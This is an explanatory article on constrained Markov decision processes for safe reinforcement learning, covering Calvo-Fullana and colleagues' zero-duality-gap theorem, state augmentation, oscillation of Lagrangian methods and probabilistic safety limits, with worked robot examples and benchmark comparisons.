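# Miguel Calvo-Fullana's constrained-MDP work as a route to safe reinforcement learning

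## What is the constrained-MDP framing, and where does Calvo-Fullana's work fit in safe RL?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions maximize a numerical reward. Safe RL deals with agents that must also avoid doing harm during training, after it, or both. One long-standing approach uses a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a model that states the safety requirements as explicit limits, separate from the reward. Miguel Calvo-Fullana, of Universitat Pompeu Fabra (UPF) in Barcelona, has worked on the mathematics of this approach with Santiago Paternain, Luiz Chamon and Alejandro Ribeiro. They study methods based on Lagrange multipliers, which are adjustable weights that set how heavily an algorithm penalizes breaking a limit.

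### From one reward to a reward with limits

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent observes a state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. Because the return is random, the agent maximises its expected value, written J(π) for a policy π.

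A CMDP adds signals besides the reward and puts limits on them. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) used the now standard notation, with cost functions C₁ to Cₘ and thresholds d₁ to dₘ. A policy is feasible if its expected total of every cost stays at or below that cost's threshold, and the agent seeks the feasible policy with the highest expected return. A cost might count the moments a robot arm spends too close to a person. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, co-written by Calvo-Fullana, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) instead required a constraint reward to reach at least c. The two forms differ only in sign, because a cost of at most d is the same as a negative cost of at least −d.

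A designer could skip the constraints and subtract a penalty from the reward instead, but the right penalty is hard to choose. Ray, Achiam and Amodei pointed out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that no formula converts a desired level of safety into a penalty before training starts. Achiam and colleagues had already found that results can be sensitive to the choice when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle while staying inside a safe zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot pursued reward and heavily violated the safety constraint. With a coefficient of 5, it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward. In a CMDP, the designer sets the safety limit directly and leaves the size of the penalty to the algorithm.

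### Two routes

Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. Route A earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 4, route B earns 6 at a cost of 0, and the average cost per trip may be at most 1. If the robot takes route A on a share p of its trips, it earns an average reward of 6 + 4p and has an average cost of 4p. The limit allows p to be at most one quarter, so the best policy takes route A on a quarter of trips and earns an average of 7. That is 1 more than the robot would earn by always taking route B, and always taking route A would break the limit.

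Suppose each unit of cost carries a penalty λ, so that route A scores 10 − 4λ and route B scores 6. The robot should always take A if λ is below 1 and always take B if λ is above 1. At λ = 1 the two routes score equally, and the Lagrangian, which is the main objective plus λ times the slack in the constraint, equals 7 for every mix of routes. This is also the best value the constrained problem allows, and the 2019 duality theorem shows that the same agreement holds for RL problems in general. But λ alone gives the robot no reason to pick the quarter-and-three-quarters mix over any other.

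### What Altman's book established

The classic treatment of such problems, Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), characterises everything a policy can achieve through its occupation measure, which is the share of (discounted) time the policy spends in each state-action pair. Expected return, multiplied by 1 − γ, is then the average of the rewards for each state-action pair, weighted by the share of time spent there. Expected cost works the same way. This is simpler than working with the policy directly, where changing one action changes which states come next, and so the value of every later choice.

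Both the objective and the limits are therefore linear. The conditions that determine which sets of shares a policy can produce are linear too. For each state, the share of time spent there must equal the share due to starting there plus γ times the share that flows in from other states. With one such equation per state and one inequality per cost, the CMDP becomes a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently. Dividing the share of each action in a state by the state's total share gives the policy. The linear-programming idea goes back to the 1980s. Altman gave it a unified theory, derived the dual programme through a Lagrangian and extended the results to infinite state spaces.

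In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is always optimal. This can fail when there are constraints, as the two routes show. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) limits the randomness needed. With M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy. The robot has one constraint and needs one extra action. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post that works through Altman's results, gives a two-state example in which requiring a deterministic policy can reduce the return by as much as the whole difference between the best policy and the worst. In the same example, the right mix of actions changes with the probability of starting in each state, which never happens without constraints.

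Randomising is awkward in practice. According to the post, a self-driving car whose behaviour depends on chance raises questions of accountability, so an engineer may well still want a deterministic policy. But even checking whether a feasible one exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. The post proves this by turning the problem of finding a closed tour through every point of a network into a CMDP with two constraints.

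### Constrained policy optimization

The linear programme requires the transition probabilities and one variable for every state-action pair, so it can't be used for a simulated humanoid whose state is a list of 102 numbers. For such problems, researchers train a neural network as the policy and improve it step by step. Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimization (CPO) to keep the cost near its limit at each step.

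An update starts with the agent running its current policy and recording what happens. From the record the algorithm estimates the advantage of each action, that is, how much better it does than the policy's average choice in that state, once for reward and once for cost. CPO then looks for the new policy with the highest expected reward advantage, subject to two conditions:

- The new policy must lie in a trust region around the old one. Its average KL divergence from the old policy, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, may be at most δ.
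- The estimated cost must respect the threshold. The estimate is the old policy's measured cost plus the new policy's expected cost advantage, divided by 1 − γ.

The second condition relies on an estimate because the agent has not yet run the new policy. The estimate uses states the old policy visited, so it is reliable only while the trust region keeps the two policies close.

A network has thousands of parameters, so CPO replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one. This gives a small problem whose solution includes a multiplier for the cost, recomputed at each update. A line search then shortens the proposed step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraint. If the policy is so far over the limit that no step inside the trust region would bring it back, CPO ignores reward and takes a recovery step aimed only at lowering cost.

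Achiam and colleagues proved that a single update can push the new policy's expected cost above the threshold by at most √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)², where ε is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy in any state. This guarantee is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε, so even an ε of 0.01 allows 14 units of cost above the limit. Reducing δ tightens the bound only in proportion to √δ. The bound also assumes that the update is solved exactly, but the working algorithm relies on samples and approximations. The team therefore added a safety margin called cost shaping, which makes the constraint also count the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state.

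In their own experiments, CPO held the constrained cost almost exactly at the limit in the simpler tasks and close to it in the others. The comparison method, which adjusted a multiplier gradually, usually ended within the limit but did not stay within it throughout training. In one case, the four-legged robot learned to run at around iteration 350, and its costs rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

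### PPO-Lagrangian

That comparison method belongs to the family Calvo-Fullana's papers analyse. The best-known member today is PPO-Lagrangian, which adds an adaptive penalty to an ordinary RL algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). The agent trains on its reward minus λ times the cost. The algorithm updates λ by adding a small step size times the difference between the measured cost and the limit, and never lets λ fall below zero. Suppose the delivery robot always takes route A and the step size is 0.1. The average cost is 4 against a limit of 1, so λ rises by 0.3 at each update until route B scores better. The cost then drops below the limit and λ starts to fall. This feedback loop can make λ oscillate.

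CPO computes a new multiplier at every update to satisfy the constraint immediately. PPO-Lagrangian carries its multiplier over from one update to the next, and the policies it produces during training are not guaranteed to satisfy the constraint. Its appeal is that it is simpler, since it needs no second-order approximations or recovery step, and engineers can add the same penalty to almost any RL algorithm. TRPO-Lagrangian, for instance, adds it to trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the method CPO is based on.

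### Safety Gym and after

The first large comparison of the two approaches reversed the 2017 result. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a suite of simulated environments for agents that must respect safety constraints while training. Ray and colleagues, who built it, combined three robots (a simple point, a wheeled car and a four-legged "Doggo") with three tasks: reaching a goal, pressing the right button and pushing a box. Each episode has a new layout of dangerous zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. Eighteen of the environments have constraints. Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost, and the limit was an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode, so a policy that spent 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe still passed.

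The team trained five algorithms, each with three random seeds. The results below are averaged over all 18 environments and scaled so that plain PPO, which ignores costs, equals 1. "Excess cost" is how far the final policy's cost exceeded the limit, and "cost rate" is the average cost over all of training.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
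| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

CPO exceeded the limit by more than half as much as an unconstrained algorithm did. The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the return. They learned almost nothing useful with the Doggo robot, where PPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.05, although plain PPO had trained the same robot to walk and do its tasks. Ray and colleagues ranked any agent that violates the constraint below every agent that satisfies it, so by their rule the Lagrangian methods performed best.

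The 2019 team blamed CPO's failure on approximation errors, in environments they judged harder than those of 2017. Achiam co-wrote both papers, so a rival's bias does not explain the reversal. Two features of the set-up may have contributed. The 2019 version of CPO left out the cost shaping that had made up for nearly all of the algorithm's approximation error in 2017. The team also tuned each class of algorithm by hand, and warned that the scores do not show the best any of them could do.

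More recent comparisons mostly use Safety Gymnasium, a successor suite from 2023, and Lagrangian methods do worse in them. In *SteinGate*'s experiments, published in 2026, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian both stayed above the cost limit for long stretches of training, while CPO earned fairly high returns with costs close to the limit or above it. The paper proposes a competing method, and researchers have little incentive to tune the baselines they compare with their own method. It also tracks costs during training, while the 2019 excess-cost figures describe the final policies. Even so, it is no longer accurate to say that Lagrangian methods hold the limit and CPO does not. CPO came out ahead in 2017 and the Lagrangian methods in 2019, but neither reliably held the limit in the 2026 experiments.

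Both remain standard baselines. *CSPO* (2026) includes them among eleven baselines on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, and one of its stated aims is to recover from violations faster and with less oscillation. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the cost threshold of its ten baselines to 0, a much stricter limit than 25 unsafe steps per episode. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) tests eight algorithms, including CPO and four Lagrangian methods, on practical problems from operations research instead of robotics.

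### Calvo-Fullana's part

Calvo-Fullana came to RL from wireless communications. The 2017 doctoral thesis was on estimation and control in networks of energy-harvesting devices, which can use only the energy they collect. By 2019 Calvo-Fullana was at the University of Pennsylvania with Paternain, Chamon and Ribeiro. UPF now lists Calvo-Fullana as a postdoctoral researcher in wireless communications under Spain's Ramón y Cajal fellowship programme. It also lists Calvo-Fullana as co-supervisor of three doctoral students with Anders Jonsson, who leads the university's AI and machine learning group.

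Miguel Calvo-Fullana's bibliographic entry lists at least 35 papers from 2015 to 2025, fewer than ten of them on constrained RL. The 2019 duality paper is the theoretical base. *Learning Safe Policies via Primal-Dual Methods* appeared the same year, and a journal article with nearly the same title followed in 2023. *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* came out in 2021. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, written with Paternain and Chamon among others and published in a journal in 2024, gives the policy the current multipliers as extra inputs. Later papers apply that idea to teams of agents that must divide tasks, and a workshop paper with Santiago Amaya-Corredor and Jonsson, listed by UPF's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research group*, treats constrained agents that coordinate over a network. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement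 Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) continues this work.

The CMDP and the adaptive penalty both predate this work. Engineers were already training agents with multipliers, and Paternain and colleagues presented their theorem as support for that practice. An algorithm that adjusts a multiplier in effect solves the dual problem, whose value is in general only an upper bound on what the constrained problem allows. Their paper argued that, for policies as general as those of deep RL, users of these algorithms had no guarantee of how far apart the two values might be. It showed that the values are equal under mild conditions, and nearly equal when a sufficiently flexible neural network represents the policy. The proof uses occupation measures, as Altman's theory does, so the advance lies less in new methods than in extending the older theory to continuous states and neural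 networks.

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) describe the common method of training an agent on its reward minus a multiplier times the cost. They cite the 2019 theorem as the reason to expect this method to reach the optimal policy, given unlimited data. Their baseline agent uses this method, while their main agent estimates future reward and future cost separately and applies the multiplier only when it chooses an action.

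## What does the duality theorem prove, and why do dual methods still oscillate?

The 2019 theorem compares two numbers, P\* and D\*. P\* is the highest expected return of any policy that satisfies the constraints. D\* is the value an algorithm reaches by adjusting the multipliers directly and changing the policy only in response to them.

For a fixed multiplier λ, the dual function d(λ) is the highest Lagrangian that any policy can achieve. Each d(λ) is an upper bound on P\*, because a policy that satisfies the constraints has no negative slack, so its Lagrangian is at least its return. D\* is the lowest of these bounds. For the delivery robot, route A exceeds the cost limit by 3 and route B stays under it by 1, so their Lagrangians are 10 − 3λ and 6 + λ. The larger of the two falls until λ = 1, where both equal 7, and then rises. D\* is therefore 7, the same as P\*.

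In many optimisation problems D\* is larger than P\*, and the difference is the duality gap. Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero in constrained RL if every reward signal is bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin. The second requirement, Slater's condition, fails when a cost can't be negative and its limit is zero, as in SB-TRPO's experiments, because no policy can keep the cost below the limit.

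### The proof

Expected return is not a concave function of the policy, so the usual duality theorem for convex problems doesn't apply directly. The proof looks instead at how the best return changes as the constraints tighten. Let P(ξ) be the best return when each threshold rises by an amount ξᵢ. By a known result, the gap is zero if Slater's condition holds and P(ξ) is concave, which means that the best return for a blend of two tightenings is at least the same blend of their best returns. The argument for concavity has four steps:

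1. Take two tightenings and an optimal policy for each.
2. Blend the occupation measures of these two policies in the chosen proportions.
3. The set of all occupation measures is convex, so some single policy produces the blend.
4. Return and constraint rewards are linear in the occupation measure. The new policy therefore satisfies the blended constraints and earns the blended return, and the best policy for those constraints does at least as well.

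Blending the two policies' action probabilities instead would not generally give this result.

The delivery robot illustrates P(ξ). If the robot is allowed an average cost of b, for any b between 0 and 4, its best average reward is 6 + b. This is a straight line with slope 1. The optimal multiplier is also 1, because it measures how much the best average reward increases when the permitted cost rises by one unit.

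### Neural policies and the inner problem

The theorem allows any policy at all, but a neural network can only approximate most of them. Paternain and colleagues showed that the dual value for networks, D\*_θ, satisfies

P\* ≥ D\*_θ ≥ P\* − (B_r0 + ‖λ‖₁ B_r) · ε / (1 − γ).

- B_r0 is the largest size of the main reward in one step, and B_r is the same for the constraint rewards.
- ε is the approximation error. For any policy, some setting of the network matches its action probabilities in every state to within a total difference of ε.
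- ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a slightly harder problem, in which every threshold is higher by B_r ε / (1 − γ).
- γ is the discount factor.

With rewards of at most 1, multipliers that sum to 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2, while the largest possible return is 100. Making ε small is the harder part. Paternain and colleagues acknowledged that networks in the literature mostly output only the mean, or sometimes the mean and variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network can't approximate every policy. For example, it can't split its choices between two widely separated actions.

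The algorithm they analysed, dual descent, updates λ by the same rule as PPO-Lagrangian, but before each update it needs a good solution to the ordinary RL problem that the current λ defines. The convergence proof assumes that, for every λ, the trained policy's Lagrangian is within a fixed δ of the maximum. Deep RL is not generally guaranteed to achieve this. The result also bounds d(λ), not the return or cost of the final policy.

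They tested how the accuracy of the inner solution affects the gap in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they solved each inner problem exactly, the gap effectively vanished. When they took a single policy-gradient step per round, the gap shrank more slowly, and their theory predicts that it will only get close to zero.

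### When the dynamics are uncertain

The proof assumes a single fixed set of transition probabilities. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* that the duality gap can be positive when agents must satisfy their constraints under the worst case in a range of possible dynamics.

Their counterexample has two states. The agent earns reward in the first state and constraint reward in the second. One action keeps the agent in the first state. The other moves it to the second with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and from there it always returns. The reward is worst when the agent leaves the first state often, while the constraint reward is worst when it leaves rarely. No single occupation measure describes both cases, so the blending argument fails. With γ = 0.5 and a constraint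 threshold of 0.1, their formulas give a best return of about 1.727 and a dual value of about 1.755.

That gap is small, and Ma and colleagues note that a positive gap doesn't rule out convergence of a primal-dual algorithm. They also cite a 2024 proof that the gap is zero for a different class of policies. But an engineer who trains in simulation and wants a guarantee for a slightly different real world can't rely on the 2019 theorem alone.

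### Why the policy keeps switching

Dual descent may never settle on a policy, even with known dynamics and perfect solutions to every inner problem. Suppose the delivery robot starts a round with λ = 0.95, the step size is 0.1, and the robot always takes the route that scores better for the current λ.

| Round | λ at start | Route | Cost | λ at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | A | 4 | 1.25 |
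| 2 | 1.25 | B | 0 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.15 | B | 0 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1.05 | B | 0 | 0.95 |

The cycle then repeats. Over four rounds the average cost is exactly 1 and the average reward is 7, the best possible. But the robot breaks the limit in the first round and gives up reward in the other three. It does not use the optimal policy in any round; that policy takes route A a quarter of the time.

A smaller step doesn't stop the robot from switching. With a step of 0.01, λ moves only between 0.995 and 1.025, but the robot still follows the sequence A, B, B, B. If the steps shrink over time, λ converges, as *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* notes for its own dual updates. But the robot's choice still flips whenever λ crosses 1.

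The switching comes from the need to mix routes. If the cost limit were 0, λ would climb from 0 to 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 and then stop, and the robot would take route B from then on, even though Slater's condition fails in that case.

### The monitoring problem

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example to show that some constrained problems have no equivalent with fixed weights. An agent moves between a home state R₀ and two regions, R₁ and R₂. From home it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return home. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and its objective is to maximize its time at home. An optimal policy chooses between the two available actions with equal probability in every state, which divides the time equally among the three states.

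Now replace the constraints with weights, so that the agent earns 1 for each step at home, λ₁ in R₁ and λ₂ in R₂:

- If both weights are below 1, the agent does best to be at home half the time. That leaves half its time for the two regions, which need two thirds between them.
- If either weight is above 1, the agent does best to settle in the region with the larger weight and never go home.
- If both weights equal 1, every state pays the same and every policy is optimal, including one that stays in R₁ forever.

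Only the last choice makes the right policy optimal, but it makes every other policy optimal too. The same difficulty arises in other problems whenever the constraints require a randomized policy. The weighted problem still has a deterministic optimal policy, so at least two policies tie at the optimal multiplier, and only some of them solve the constrained problem.

The 2019 and 2021 papers share all four authors but seem to contradict each other. The first describes a "fundamental equivalence" between the constrained problem and its dual, and says that solving the dual gives the solution. The second says the constrained and weighted problems are "not equivalent". Both are partly right. The optimal values match, and every optimal policy of the constrained problem also maximises the Lagrangian at λ\*. But a policy that maximises the Lagrangian at λ\* can fail to solve the constrained problem,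 so knowing λ\* may not reveal an optimal policy. The 2021 paper is more careful, and its correction matters for anyone deploying a trained agent.

Girstl and colleagues have not taken it up. A zero duality gap doesn't justify their expectation that the standard method will reach the optimal policy, as the two examples show. Their agents always take the highest-scoring action except during occasional random exploration, so with a fixed multiplier they could not deliberately mix two routes either.

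### State augmentation

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' solution is to keep the switching and make it part of the deployed agent. Their method has two phases.

The algorithm samples many combinations of states and multipliers, and trains the policy to maximise the weighted reward for the multipliers it is given. This is an ordinary RL problem, and the multipliers don't follow any update rule during training.

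In deployment, the multipliers start at zero. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps, called an epoch, then updates the multipliers from the constraint rewards it collected, and repeats this for as long as it operates. Each multiplier records the accumulated shortfall, but it can't fall below zero, so the agent gets only limited credit for exceeding a threshold in the past. A delivery robot built this way would keep repeating A, B, B, B by design.

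The team proved two things about the resulting run. With probability one, the long-run average of every constraint reward reaches its threshold. The expected long-run average of the main reward is at least P\* − ηB²/2, where η is the step size and B is the largest possible distance between a constraint reward and its threshold in a single step. For the delivery robot with η = 0.1 and B = 3, the guaranteed average is 6.55, and the robot in fact gets the full 7. These results rest on several assumptions:

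- Some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare.
- The constraint rewards are bounded.
- The average collected in an epoch is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average. The paper's appendix replaces this with long enough epochs and a technical condition on the dual function, at the price of a slightly weaker reward guarantee.
- The policy exactly maximises the weighted reward for every multiplier that comes up, which a trained network does only approximately.

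The proof also relies on the 2019 theorem for its zero duality gap, but that theorem covers discounted totals, and the 2021 problem uses long-run averages. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, credit another 2026 paper with proving strong duality for a broad class of average-reward problems.

In their main experiment, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues placed an agent in a square with four regions and required it to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in them, respectively. After a million training iterations, they ran it 100 times for 200,000 steps each, and it met all four targets in every run. The test was fairly easy because the targets add up to only half of the agent's time and the main reward was zero, so the agent had no incentive to leave the regions. The experiment therefore supports the claim about constraints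 but doesn't test the one about reward.

They also compared their method with a primal-dual one on the three-state problem. With state augmentation, the policy switched in the same rollout as the multiplier crossed 1. The primal-dual learner's multiplier crossed 1 at about rollout 382,000, but its policy switched only at about rollout 390,000, because it had to relearn the other behaviour. During those roughly 8,000 rollouts, the multiplier and the shortfall both kept growing. The length of the lag depends partly on the settings, since the primal-dual run used a multiplier step 200 times smaller. But the augmented policy doesn't have to relearn either behaviour, because it already contains both.

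Yu and colleagues added the accumulated violation, rather than a multiplier, to the state. Their agent receives a penalty when the violation grows and a bonus when it shrinks. This rule is fixed, so the agent doesn't have to keep adapting to a changing multiplier. For problems small enough to list every state and action, they proved that lost reward and total violation both grow at most in proportion to √T over T steps, up to logarithmic factors. The average violation per step therefore shrinks at a known rate, whereas the 2021 guarantee describes only the limit. However, their algorithm requires the reward and constraint functions in advance and has no version for neural networks.

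### Damping the multiplier

Some oscillation instead occurs because the multiplier reacts too slowly. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinary update as integral control. Apart from the floor at zero, λ is proportional to the sum of all past violations. It builds up slowly when costs rise and stays high after they fall.

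In 2020 Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed using the PID controller, a standard remedy from control engineering. It adds a term proportional to the current violation, which reacts immediately, and another for how fast the violation is changing. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, credit the PID method with fast and stable convergence, though they list oscillation as a weakness of primal-dual methods in general. But Zhang and colleagues consider the PID method fragile because its performance depends heavily on three hand-tuned settings.

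Their own method uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It estimates the disturbance to the cost from noise and policy changes, and corrects λ for it. It also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly down to the limit. The table shows the percentage of training in which each method violated the constraint on two simulated driving tasks.

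| Base algorithm and task | Ordinary update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO, CarPush | 55 | 45 | 29 |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| DDPG, CarPush | 66 | 52 | 47 |
| DDPG, RacecarGoal | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| TD3, CarPush | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC did best in every row, but on RacecarGoal it barely helped DDPG and TD3, two algorithms that reuse old experience. Even in its best result, it violated the constraint during 29% of training. The team's stability proofs apply to a simplified model of how the cost responds to λ, and they don't show that training converges to an optimal policy.

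Damping can reduce delay and overshoot, but it can't remove switching that is inherent in the problem. If the delivery robot fully re-optimises for each λ, it will always choose all A or all B, however the controller sets λ. A learner that gradually changes its policy passes through mixtures of A and B, and a well-damped controller might hold it near the right one. None of these experiments separates oscillation caused by delay and overshoot from oscillation caused by this switching, so they don't show how much of the remaining oscillation better tuning could remove.

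### Making the final policy converge

Another line of work changes the objective so that the right mixture becomes the best choice. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the usual guarantees for primal-dual methods apply to a mixture policy, which stores every policy from training and picks one at random. This takes a lot of memory, and the chosen policy may badly violate the constraints. Engineers therefore deploy the final policy, which the guarantees don't cover. A last-iterate guarantee holds for this final policy.

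Their method adds a penalty that grows with the square of the constraint violation. For the delivery robot at λ = 1, the ordinary Lagrangian equals 7 for every share p of trips on route A. With a penalty strength of 1, the augmented Lagrangian is 7 − ½(4p − 1)², which has a single peak at p = ¼. The weight on the constraint now depends on how well the current policy satisfies it, so the argument about fixed weights in the monitoring problem doesn't apply. The proportional term in a PID controller has a similar effect, which may help explain why it reduces oscillation.

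Lu and colleagues proved that their method's final policy misses the best return and each threshold by at most a chosen error. The proof covers policies that store a separate probability for each state and action, and log-linear policies, which compute probabilities from a weighted sum of features. It assumes that the agent can start in any state and, for log-linear policies, that the features are expressive enough. The number of policy-gradient evaluations grows as one over the sixth power of the error, so halving the error could take 64 times as many. On a small cliff-walking problem, the primal-dual method oscillated while their method converged smoothly.

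For neural networks, they offer experiments but no proof. Their method performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO on continuous-control tasks from Safety Gymnasium. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) builds on dual descent and still studies one of the simplest cases, comparing its method with a primal-dual one on a constrained choice between two options, similar to the robot's two routes.

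## How much safety does a limit on expected cost give?

Even an algorithm that met every constraint exactly would guarantee only an average cost. Safety Gym, for example, sets a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. One robot might spend 25 steps of every episode too close to a person. Another might be safe in 39 episodes out of 40 and unsafe for all 1,000 steps of the remaining one. Both average 25 unsafe steps per episode, so both satisfy the constraint. In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) object that a policy can violate safety in every run and still satisfy the constraint, whereas in autonomous driving a single collision is unacceptable. This criticism comes from inside the group, since Paternain also co-wrote the duality theorem.

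### Four kinds of limit

An expectation constraint limits the average cost over all runs. A conditional value at risk (CVaR) constraint limits the average cost of the worst runs, for example the worst 5%. A chance constraint limits the probability that a run contains any unsafe step. An almost-sure constraint must hold in every run, apart from events of probability zero. It can cap the total cost of each run or, in its strictest form, forbid unsafe steps.

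| Measure | Robot 1: 25 unsafe steps in every run | Robot 2: 1,000 unsafe steps in one run out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 25 | 25 |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of runs | 25 | 500 |
| Probability of any unsafe step | 100% | 2.5% |
| Highest cost of any run | 25 | 1,000 |

Which robot is safer depends on the harm that contact causes. If a brief contact only scratches paint, the first robot is better because it never has a disastrous run. If any contact could kill someone, the second is far better.

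A limit on the average cost restricts the other measures a little. By Markov's inequality, a policy with an average cost of 25 can reach a cost of 500 in at most 5% of its runs. But the inequality gives no useful limit on the probability of at least one unsafe step unless the permitted average is below 1.

### From an average to a whole run

Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, answered the objection by making the average very small. They call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent stays in a set of safe states for the whole run. They had no practical way to optimise this probability directly without knowing the transition probabilities. Ordinary RL methods can limit the expected number of unsafe steps, however, and a strict enough limit gives the guarantee they wanted. If a run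 has T + 1 steps and the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, the policy is (1 − δ)-safe. The proof takes two lines:

1. Let N be the number of unsafe steps in a run. Every unsafe run has N ≥ 1, and every safe run has N = 0.
2. The average of N is therefore at least the probability of an unsafe run, so that probability is at most δ.

For a run of 1,000 steps and δ = 0.01, the agent must be safe on 999.99 steps on average. That allows one unsafe step in 100,000, a limit 2,500 times stricter than Safety Gym's. The designer doesn't have to tune the threshold, because it depends only on δ and the length of the run.

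With discounting, an unsafe step at time t counts as γᵗ, so every unsafe step up to time T counts as at least γᵀ. If the expected discounted total of unsafe steps is at most δγᵀ, the expected number up to time T is at most δ, and the policy is (1 − δ)-safe until then. This limit shrinks quickly as the horizon grows. With γ = 0.95, T = 100 and δ = 0.001, it is about 0.000006, while a run that is always unsafe has a discounted total of 20. With T = 500, it is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is close to the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic for numbers near 20. A discount factor closer to 1 makes the limit much less strict. With γ = 0.999 and T = 100, it is about 0.0009.

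The discounted guarantee never covers all future time. Paternain and colleagues argue that this limitation comes from the problem, not their method. For instance, even under a stable controller, a system with Gaussian noise has some chance at every moment of being arbitrarily far from where it should be.

### What the tighter limit costs

The condition is stricter than necessary when unsafe steps come in clusters. Suppose a policy is unsafe in one run out of 200, and stays unsafe for 100 steps in that run. It is safe in 99.5% of runs, yet its expected number of unsafe steps per run is 0.5, fifty times the limit for a 99% guarantee. If each step is unsafe independently of the others, the condition is only slightly stricter than necessary. For runs of 1,000 steps, it allows one unsafe step in 100,000, while the guarantee actually requires a rate of no more than about one in 99,500.

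A policy that meets the stricter limit may not exist. Paternain and colleagues proved that one exists if some policy is (1 − δ/(T + 1))-safe. In the 1,000-step example, the designer needs to know that a 99.999% safe policy exists to be sure of finding a 99% safe one. They concede that checking this is as hard as solving the original problem, so the result is useful only when experience suggests that such a policy exists.

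Very low rates of unsafe runs are also hard to measure. A tester who observes 300 runs, all of them safe, can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one run in 100 is unsafe. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 is unsafe, the tester needs about 3,000 runs, all of them safe.

The multiplier has the same difficulty during training. Suppose the algorithm updates λ after every 1,000-step run, with step size η and δ = 0.01. A safe run lowers λ by 0.01η, while a run with one unsafe step raises it by 0.99η. A run that is unsafe throughout raises λ by almost 1,000η, and it then takes about 100,000 safe runs to bring λ back to its old value. As a policy becomes safer, the algorithm therefore has fewer unsafe events to learn from, and λ rises more sharply when one occurs.

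### The navigation experiment

Paternain and colleagues tested their method on an agent that had to cross a square containing five obstacles. The reward at each step was minus the squared distance to the goal, and γ was 0.95. Each obstacle had its own multiplier and its own constraint, with a required safety level of 0.999. They trained the agent for 40,000 iterations and regularly tested it with 500 runs.

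Average safety reached the required level for all five obstacles after about 10,000 iterations, and the final policy was safer than required. The multipliers showed which obstacles were hardest to avoid. An L-shaped obstacle near the goal had the largest, 2.835, and a round one in the middle of the map had the smallest, 1.128. When the team removed one obstacle at a time and retrained the agent, the reward improved most without the L-shaped obstacle and least without the round one.

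They then replaced the adaptive multipliers with one fixed weight for all five obstacles. With a weight of 1.128, the agent didn't reach the required safety level even on average. With 2.835, it was safe but earned less reward than the agent with adaptive multipliers. This shows that a good weight is hard to guess, but the comparison is a little unfair to fixed weights, because a designer could give each obstacle its own fixed weight and they didn't test that.

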